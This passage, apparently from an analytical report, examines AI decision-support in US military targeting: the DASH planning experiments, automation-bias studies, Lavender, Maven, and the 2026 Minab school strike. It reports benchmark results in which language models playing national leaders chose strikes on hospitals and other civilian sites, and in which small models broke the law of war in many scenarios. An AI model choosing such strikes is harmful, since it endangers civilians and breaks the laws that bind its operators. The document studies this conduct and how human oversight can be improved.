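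The Pentagon promised rigorous testing but published no error rates with the announcement. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official from outside the project described great enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, but expected that governing them all would be nearly impossible. In the same article, Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word or word fragment, so some tasks are too complex for it to perform reliably. An agent can get around much of this theoretical limit by passing the heavy calculation to a conventional solver. The governance problem seems more serious, because a solver can't help a headquarters find out which of its several hundred home-made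 agents is using an old target list.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best public evidence on how well software generates options comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments in Las Vegas. In each experiment, software developers watch military crews solve simulated problems, build tools for one part of the job within about two weeks, and then compare how crews perform with and without the tools.

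| Round | Task | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build complete courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% viable | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked tasks | One assignment in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time, by one captain's account |
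| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and build courses of action | No figures | No figures |

In an earlier round, DASH-1, AI made planning about seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made. In DASH-2, six companies and one military team built tools to choose the best weapon for an identified target. The software produced each option about 400 times as fast as people did. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

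Some of the software's options wouldn't have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the programme, told reporters that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such subtle errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. In this case the software was missing a constraint. It had no basis for rejecting the weapon unless someone had specified that cloud blocks the sensor.

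The official account is more favourable and puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both descriptions may be right, because people under pressure also produce bad plans. According to the official account, one correction to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90. At 70 percent, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would have been invalid.

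The time the software saves therefore depends on how long its options take to check. Suppose an expert needs one minute per option. Reviewing all ten would take ten minutes, so the crew would save about six of its original sixteen minutes. If the officer needs only one workable plan and stops at the first good one, they would check 1.4 plans on average at a 70 percent success rate. This would preserve nearly all of the software's speed advantage, but only if the officer can spot the problem with the infrared weapon, which automation bias makes less certain.

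### What the 97 percent figure means

DASH-3 expanded the task from choosing a weapon to building the whole plan. Operators from the US, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled warship. The software accounted for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. The best tool produced viable plans 97 percent of the time, twice the human rate.

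Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports Ohlund's own substantial caveats. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems involving several services and put people under time pressure. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of background material, and people forgot much of it. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The experiment also used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, and staff introduced weather effects by hand.

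The result is still useful, because planners have to remember 20 pages of weapons data under stress, and software that can do this is an advantage. But a staff that knows its own equipment and area would probably do better than 48 percent, and a tool that receives messy data would probably do worse than 97 percent.

The comparison also sets the best software against typical people. Some of the best tool's lead over its rivals may be luck. If seven equally good tools each got 85 percent of plans right in the long run, and each produced 30 plans, the highest score would average about 93 percent. Luck on that scale can't explain the 49-point gap between software and people, but the average tool would have been a fairer comparison. The Air Force's account doesn't give the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind the percentages.

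Even viable plans needed more work. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good place to start. The problems were simulated, with no live enemy trying to defeat the plan. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute. If software performed each step correctly 97 percent of the time, and errors were independent and uncorrected, about 67 percent of plans would get through all 13 steps without an error.

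### The 2026 rounds

The Air Force began linking steps in May 2026, in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, a second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the support each choice would need. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the tools came from different developers and exchanged data through software from the Air Force Research Laboratory. This arrangement would let the Air Force replace one weak component without buying a whole new system.

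There is less evidence on performance than there was in 2025. Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment a week earlier, and could now finish five or six in that time. Some of the improvement may have come from the week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way but that "initial trends" showed much faster decisions. Neither account includes the share of plans that were viable.

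In another DASH round in July, teams built tools to recommend actions and generate courses of action, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). The experiment's design had improved. Henley describes runs with and without the companies' tools, live measurements of each run, and rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Her September article gives no speed or accuracy figures. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they will make a single "percent viable" figure harder to define.

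### Testing the models' legal and moral choices

A viable plan can still be illegal. Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, built a benchmark in October 2025 to measure how often language models choose strikes that would endanger civilians. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises, 30 per model, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each crisis, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. Half the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals, and five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilian and military purposes.

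The benchmark counts strikes on civilian and dual-use sites separately because striking a civilian site breaks a clear legal rule, whereas a dual-use site may be a lawful target after a careful assessment. Drinkall assigned each strike an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, based on the average of three real attacks. These estimates provide two more measures, the average expected deaths per strike and the worst single strike in each simulation.

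| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 and 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | Two thirds | 17.4 | 24.9, then 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | About one third | 16.8 | 13.4, then 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | One sixth | 14.8 | 12.5, then 23.3 |

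All three models chose some civilian targets, and the expected harm per strike rose as the crises went on. The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini. The models didn't differ reliably in how often they struck dual-use targets, and the region made little consistent difference.

Six countries taking three actions each over 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation. Picking at random from the list of actions would produce about 42 civilian strikes, so even Llama avoided them most of the time. That isn't reassuring enough for targeting, where one attack on a hospital is a disaster, but it suggests that the models distinguished civilian strikes from other actions.

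Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the death estimates are useful only for comparing models. The models also acted as national leaders rather than staff advisers. Wargames that use language models this way are more informative about escalation than about the quality of advice in a headquarters.

Newer work partly fills these gaps. Li and colleagues tested nine models on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Some scenarios involved human shields or military equipment beside protected buildings. The strongest closed models mostly complied with the law, while small models designed to run on field equipment broke it in nearly 70 percent of cases where a legal constraint applied. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering reduced violations. Performance fell sharply when information was missing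 or the researchers compressed the models to fit on weaker hardware.

The result for small models matters because a headquarters near the front can't count on a connection to a large data centre. James Mazol, the senior Pentagon research official, told Harper's conference audience that secure computing power was one of the department's biggest challenges, and that it was looking at containerised computers for troops in the field. Headquarters near the front will face the most pressure to use smaller models, and they are also the most likely to have incomplete information.

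*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests models more directly, with 519 questions based on the law of war, US rules of engagement and military ethics regulations, and measures whether they answer correctly or refuse. Such tests are easier to repeat than long simulations, but Drinkall argues that refusing a plainly unlawful order is too low a standard, because harmful tendencies may emerge only over a series of decisions.

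His most practical finding is that changing the model can change the advice. The Pentagon is already having to switch models. According to CSIS, Maven Smart System's language-model functions ran on Anthropic's Claude until a dispute over limits on its use led the Pentagon to order its suppliers to remove it. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide models for classified networks. A new model may work with the same screen and questions, but the Pentagon would need to repeat the legal and tactical tests before assuming that it ranks options the same way.

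## How people approve or reject a machine's recommendation

The officer now has a ranked list of ways to hit the launcher and must pick one or reject them all. If the software has mistaken a lorry for a launcher, or the no-strike list is out of date, the officer is supposed to notice before anyone fires. Whether the officer notices depends on how much time and evidence they have, and on how people behave when a machine has already given them an answer.

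### What an approval involves

The officer sees Maven's flag, the video behind it and the weapons it proposes. To approve a strike, the officer must judge that the object is a launcher, that the attack is lawful and that the weapon suits the target. A sharp video may settle whether the object is a launcher, but it won't show who is in the farmhouse beside the wood. For that, the officer needs other imagery, an up-to-date no-strike list or a call to somebody who knows the area.

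The Pentagon doesn't publish how long reviews take, but the volume of targets gives a rough idea of the limits. According to GZERO Media's summary of Katrina Manson's account, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models and 5,000 afterwards. If 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours a day and did nothing else, each target would get about 14 minutes of one reviewer's time at the lower volume and just under three at the higher. Many of these targets never lead to a strike, so the ones that do may get longer, but somebody still has to look at the others before ruling them out.

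The commander who approves a strike answers for it, although other people chose the model, set its confidence threshold and maintained the no-strike list. To assign responsibility fairly after a mistake, investigators need to know what the software recommended and what the commander checked. They may not even know whether software was involved. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* says the Pentagon, when asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, replied that it couldn't determine whether AI had been used.

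Congress has considered several remedies. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal that would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. These records would be more useful if they also showed which evidence the officer opened. The Pentagon's main directive on human judgement is about autonomous weapons, so the rules for advisory software are less clear. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House plan would require guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force.

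### What a reviewer's checking is worth

Human approval protects people only to the extent that the reviewer catches errors. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 strikes and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors lets 10 through, and one who catches 30 percent lets 35 through. In both cases a human approved every strike that went ahead, which satisfies a rule that a human must make the final decision.

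| Recommendations | Wrong ones | Errors the reviewer catches | Wrong ones approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30% | 35 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 30% | 14 | 1.4% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 30% | 175 | 3.6% |

The third row shows how better software can lead to worse results. The developers have cut errors from 50 to 20, but if the reviewer relaxes and catches only 30 percent of them, more wrong recommendations get through than with the worse software and a careful reviewer. In the last row, the software is no less accurate than at the start, but it produces five times as many recommendations and the reviewer has less time for each, so wrong approvals rise from 10 to 175.

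The table is calculated for a reviewer who approves every correct recommendation, but real reviewers also reject some of these. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but make the system useless. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors but rejects 20 percent of the 950 correct recommendations, the force loses 190 correct recommendations, which in air defence could include some to intercept real incoming missiles.

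### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. In an error of commission, somebody acts on bad advice, such as a recommendation to fire at a lorry. In an error of omission, somebody fails to act because the software gave no alert, as when an officer stops looking at a wood because the map shows nothing there.

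Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. It can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

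People check a machine's recommendations less closely when it has usually been right, which is reasonable but creates a problem when errors are rare. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software whose accuracy was constantly high than with software whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. A developer therefore can't assume that reviewers will catch the same share of errors after the software improves.

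### The nine-country and West Point experiments

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the first large experiment on how people respond to a machine's advice in a military setting, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In 2022 they asked 9,000 adults in the US, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and those with more knowledge judged it better. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

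For the newer study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited all 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

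The participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and time limits of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave their own answer first, and in most rounds they then received advice and could change it. The researchers randomly varied three things: whether the adviser was an AI or a human, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was correct. In a control condition, participants received no advice. The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, where enough of the aircraft was visible for participants to check the advice themselves.

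| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (estimate and 95% confidence interval) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

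The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. The estimates in the third row adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it, so those differences don't seem to explain the whole gap. A practice score of 52 percent is about what people would get by guessing, since there were only two possible answers. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an adviser, so calling this automation bias is a little harsh.

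The scores also allow an estimate of how often people caught the AI's errors. If the cadets started with the right answer 77 percent of the time and abandoned it on wrong advice in 8 percent of rounds, they would end up right in about 69 percent of the rounds in which the AI was wrong. The same calculation gives 34 percent for the public. These figures are approximate because practice had no time pressure, but they suggest that the cadets missed most of the AI's errors because they misidentified the aircraft themselves, and a smaller share because they deferred to the machine. Teaching reviewers to recognise aircraft might therefore help at least as much as warning them about automation bias.

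The algorithm aversion figures are much less convincing. The researchers counted participants as averse if they rejected correct advice, which should mean that they answered wrongly, heard the right answer and kept their own. But the comparison covers 1,592 rounds for the public, which is close to the total number with AI advice (702 people did five easier rounds each, with advice in about 45 percent of them, or about 1,580 rounds). It therefore seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who was right from the start and stayed right would then count as averse. This would also explain the high rate. If the advice was correct in half the rounds, an aversion rate of 45 percent means that people "rejected" about 90 percent of the correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the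 AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The automation-bias result doesn't have this problem, because it counts only participants who changed a right answer to a wrong one. The cadets were probably right more often to begin with, which gave them more chances to make this mistake, but they still made it less often.

The researchers favour West Point's training in decision-making and AI as the explanation for the difference, but admit that they can't prove it. They didn't assign anyone to receive training, and the groups differed in other ways. The cadets were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the comparison group, and they took the test three years after that group, when ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many more people. The researchers argue that the delay doesn't matter because recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the task, but attitudes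 to the adviser could still have changed.

Cadets are also not targeteers, and the test differed from work in a headquarters in ways that probably made errors easier to catch. The AI was wrong about half the time, so participants had little chance to become complacent, although they didn't get feedback after the practice rounds. They also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas officers using Maven often first notice an object because the software flagged it. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission.

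### Lavender and Maven

Evidence from actual wars is more relevant but much harder to verify. The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man. According to the report, the army knew from a sample that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong.

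At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking each target's sex, even perfectly, would catch very few of these errors, because the people the sources described as wrongly listed included police officers, civil defence workers and men who shared a name with a militant.

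The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reporting about seconds-long reviews was probably incorrect. They attribute the outcome to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. But David Kovar, a cyber and AI specialist with US defence contracts, told The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that Israel "really weren't putting humans in the loop to validate" the targets.

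Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the army's logs, but the two call for different remedies. If reviewers were rushing, more time and better evidence would help. If commanders had decided that a 90 percent chance of being a militant was enough, even a careful reviewer would have approved the same targets. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. In such cases the fault lies with the organisation, and testing individual officers for automation bias won't reveal it.

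The American evidence is thinner. The Army artillery targeter whom Manson describes was sceptical of Maven at first but came round to it, and eventually found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. According to GZERO Media's summary, Manson found more broadly that the process has become so fast that it is quietly eroding people's ability to cross-check.

This is one man's experience, and it doesn't show that he accepted anything he should have rejected. He was right to accept nearly all the flags if nearly all of them were correct. The flags also marked only potential targets, and there were further steps before a strike. But his change of attitude is what one would expect from Lyell and Coiera's review, and he had little information to help him tell a good flag from a bad one.

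### Whether approval amounts to control

US officials insist that people make every decision and that the software helps them decide well. In a statement broadcast by Democracy Now!, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that AI tools sift through vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can "cut through the noise". Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*) that he was confident there was a human in the loop during strikes. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, summarises the argument proponents often make that the tools reduce the mental burden on commanders and improve their understanding of the situation.

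An officer who no longer has to gather data by hand could spend an extra 15 minutes considering whether a strike is lawful. People working without AI also get tired and make mistakes, so it is fair to compare AI-supported decisions with the old process rather than a perfect one.

Commanders can use the time they save either to examine each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Manson's figures and the pace of US strikes on Iran in 2026 suggest that at least some of that time has gone into striking more targets. The Pentagon could strengthen its case considerably by publishing how many minutes of human review each approved strike received before and after Maven.

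Human approval may not be enough to ensure control, witnesses told a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, on 16 September 2026, because AI's growing role in choosing targets leaves less time to intervene, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance, and none from the Pentagon.

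Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026) relays, in Russian, an article's conclusion that the person deciding needs enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. This is a better test than whether a human clicked the button. An officer with three minutes and no access to the original video lacks both the time and the information. Authority is easier to overlook. If rejecting a recommendation requires a written explanation and a call to a superior, while approving it takes one click, the officer has formal authority to reject it but a strong incentive to approve it.

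More than 200 civil society groups and advocates went further in June, calling for an immediate halt to AI in kill chains, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). They argued that a human in the loop can't prevent the harm and risks becoming a means of "rubber-stamping" killing at greater speed. The evidence doesn't support such a general conclusion. The cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they could check, even with only a few seconds to look at each aircraft. The failure the coalition describes can certainly happen, but its frequency depends on conditions that armed forces can change.

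### Which measures have evidence behind them

The best-supported measure is to make reviewers check the evidence themselves. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the software's output and verify it independently. For the launcher, this could mean showing the officer the video without a label, asking what the object is, and only then revealing the software's answer. This takes longer, and most of the research behind it is civilian.

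Explanations of how the software reached a recommendation have a more mixed record. According to the same review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Fluent reasoning from a language model can make a wrong target more convincing to an officer without adding any evidence.

Telling reviewers how well a system has been tested affects their behaviour. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the comparison group hardly responded. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. That is fair given what the cadets knew, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong whichever description they saw. A good test record can therefore mislead a careful reviewer if the system was tested in different conditions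 from those it is used in, such as in a desert when the launcher is in a snowy wood.

Both experiments suggest that people who know more about AI have better judgement, but neither tested training directly by randomly assigning people to a course and testing them afterwards. The Dunning-Kruger pattern also gives some reason to worry that an hour-long introduction could increase people's confidence more than their competence.

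There is even less evidence for more elaborate interfaces. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose software that attaches a confidence level and a rationale to its advice, and gets less authority when conditions become uncertain. They tested it in a computer simulation of a planned cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. For the first 30 simulated minutes, the simulated operator and the software learned from each other and trust grew. Then trust collapsed faster than the oversight mechanism could reduce the software's authority. No real operators took part, and the researchers chose the starting values and the equations. As printed, one equation makes the operator's mental load fall when more of the work stays manual, the opposite of what they describe. The simulation can help people think about what could go wrong, but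 it can't show that the interface would help real operators.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports on a House bill, introduced in July, that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. This fits the research well, but a second look at the same drone video shouldn't count as a separate source. A report from a soldier who can see the target area would be much better.

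The usual objection to independent checks, that they would give up the speed that justified the software, is serious for a launcher that will drive off in ten minutes. For targets that stay put, the checks would mostly require more staff. If each check takes one person ten minutes, 5,000 targets a day would need about 833 hours of work, or 70 people on 12-hour shifts. Adding them to a cell of 20 would make 90 people, still a small fraction of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war.

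Armed forces could also measure the catch rate directly by adding recommendations they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security does something similar when it inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags. In a live targeting system, a fake target might reach a gun crew, so the test belongs in exercises, with the workload and time limits reviewers would face in a war.

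## The 2026 Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

The US air campaign against Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, is the largest known wartime use of an AI decision support system. It began on 28 February 2026, alongside an Israeli campaign, and its first phase lasted 38 days. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the military used Maven Smart System for strike missions "across the entire battlespace" (DefenseScoop, *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*). On the first day of the campaign, a missile, almost certainly American, hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

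### Targets proposed, approved and struck

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to military fact sheets and statements that Defense One (2026) collected. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April. That is an average of about 320 targets a day over the 37 days after the first. The figure counts targets, although many articles call them "strikes", and one target can take several strikes. The Israeli military, for example, had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

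The number of targets the software proposed is much less clear than the number US forces struck. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" on the first day. If the software proposed 1,000 targets and US forces struck more than 1,000, either reviewers rejected almost nothing or many targets came from elsewhere. It seems more likely that people have mistaken the number struck for the number proposed. The Pentagon hasn't published how many targets commanders approved or rejected, so outsiders can't work out a rejection rate.

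Katrina Manson claims that Maven can process 5,000 targets a day, about five times as many as US forces struck on the first day of the Iran campaign.

Maven's contribution to the pace is also uncertain. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven existed. But Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command called the opening assault nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If he was comparing numbers of targets, the US could strike about half as many in 2003 without Maven. A tenfold gain may be right for output per analyst, since the 2003 targeting cell was enormous, but it is hard to believe for the force as a whole.

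People used the software heavily. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*) that classified use of Maven rose 89 percent from one month to the next. Peak daily use of language models rose about 45-fold, to some 20 billion tokens (words and word fragments). That count doesn't distinguish summarising an intelligence report from proposing a target, and the Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran.

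Most accounts name Claude as the language model involved, but IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* describes a sworn statement in which the Pentagon credited xAI's Grok with helping to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The Pentagon made the statement to help block a lawsuit against xAI's data centres, so it had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance.

### What the pace shows about checking

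A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but reviewers can work in parallel. With 20 teams working around the clock, each target would get about 29 minutes of review.

Most of the first day's targets probably didn't need a full review that day. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the opening strikes as "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. If the same 20 teams had spread 1,000 reviews over two weeks of 12-hour shifts, each review could have taken more than three hours. The figure of 20 teams is hypothetical because the Pentagon hasn't published the real number.

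Targets that appear during the fighting give officers much less time to decide. *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* (Lopez, 2026) reports Caine's figure of 4,000 "dynamic" targets, which emerged when aircraft were already in the air. That is only about 105 a day, but an officer may have had minutes to decide on each before the target moved or the aircraft ran short of fuel. The campaign's average pace doesn't show how often officers had so little time.

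A slow pace wouldn't prove that the checks were good either. A reviewer could spend three hours on a target and still confidently approve it if the record was wrong and nothing prompted them to compare it with newer images. The Minab school appears to have been on a list that the military prepared before the war, so the 86-second figure has little bearing on that strike.

### How the school became a target

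Most of what follows comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its findings.

The school building used to be part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes that satellite images from 2013 show the two as one compound. According to The Washington Post's analysis of later images, from 2015 a wall separated the school from the base, there were separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017. Although many pupils came from families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions, according to a union representative interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), those ties didn't make the school a lawful target.

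The US record of the site was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of potential targets, and each entry has a reference number and an office responsible for updating it. For Minab, that office was probably either the DIA itself or Central Command's intelligence staff. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that the main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, and that its automated replacement is years late.

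In 2019 an analyst noticed that the naval facility seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database entry. This account comes from a letter by 25 Democratic senators that relies on press reports (U.S. Senate, 2026).

Old imagery may only partly explain the error. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the wall and the play area, so someone could have caught the error by comparing them with earlier images.

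The next chance to recheck the intelligence came when Central Command assembled its target lists. The platform staff used to develop targets displayed warnings that the intelligence on some sites was old and needed rechecking. Two sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". According to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), which relays the CNN report, the commanders didn't want to delay the lists significantly.

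Central Command officers then created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* and The New York Times (2026). Sources disagree about what the officers thought they were targeting. One told The Washington Post that the list identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Legal advisers normally review a target and a three-star commander approves it, but nobody has said publicly who approved this one. The military also has an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone requested it, though a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign.

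Iranian authorities put the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 a.m. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes satellite images that show at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and another on the school. The Independent's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) reports that staff had been calling parents to collect their children early. One father, Abdollah Karyanipak, told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when a missile hit. Both his sons died. His account would fit the official time if the missiles hit the base first, but the provincial governor put the attack on the school itself at 10:45.

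The evidence that the missile was American is strong. Just Security describes fragments consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile and footage, located by the investigative group Bellingcat, of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base that day. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. A US official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault.

### The death toll

| Source | Total killed | Children among them |
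|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as reported by CNN | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Iranian state media, as reported by The Washington Post | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Senators' letter, based on press reports | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Michigan Public | At least 165 | "Many" |
| The Independent | More than 150 | Most |

The sources give fairly close totals but differ more on how many of the dead were adults. Iranian state media counted 14, all of them teachers according to CNN, while the senators' figures imply about 55. A higher number is plausible because parents were arriving at the school. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified videos and photographs of the aftermath and funerals, and examined satellite images of the cemetery where families apparently buried victims. But Iran has restricted access, and no independent count seems to have settled the death toll. On any of these figures,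 the strike is among the deadliest US attacks on civilians in decades, and the senators wrote that it would be the worst since 1991 if the reports were true.

### The unpublished investigation

US officials seem to have understood quickly what had gone wrong. Reuters reported on 5 March that an internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A general from outside Central Command then led a formal investigation and submitted a report in April.

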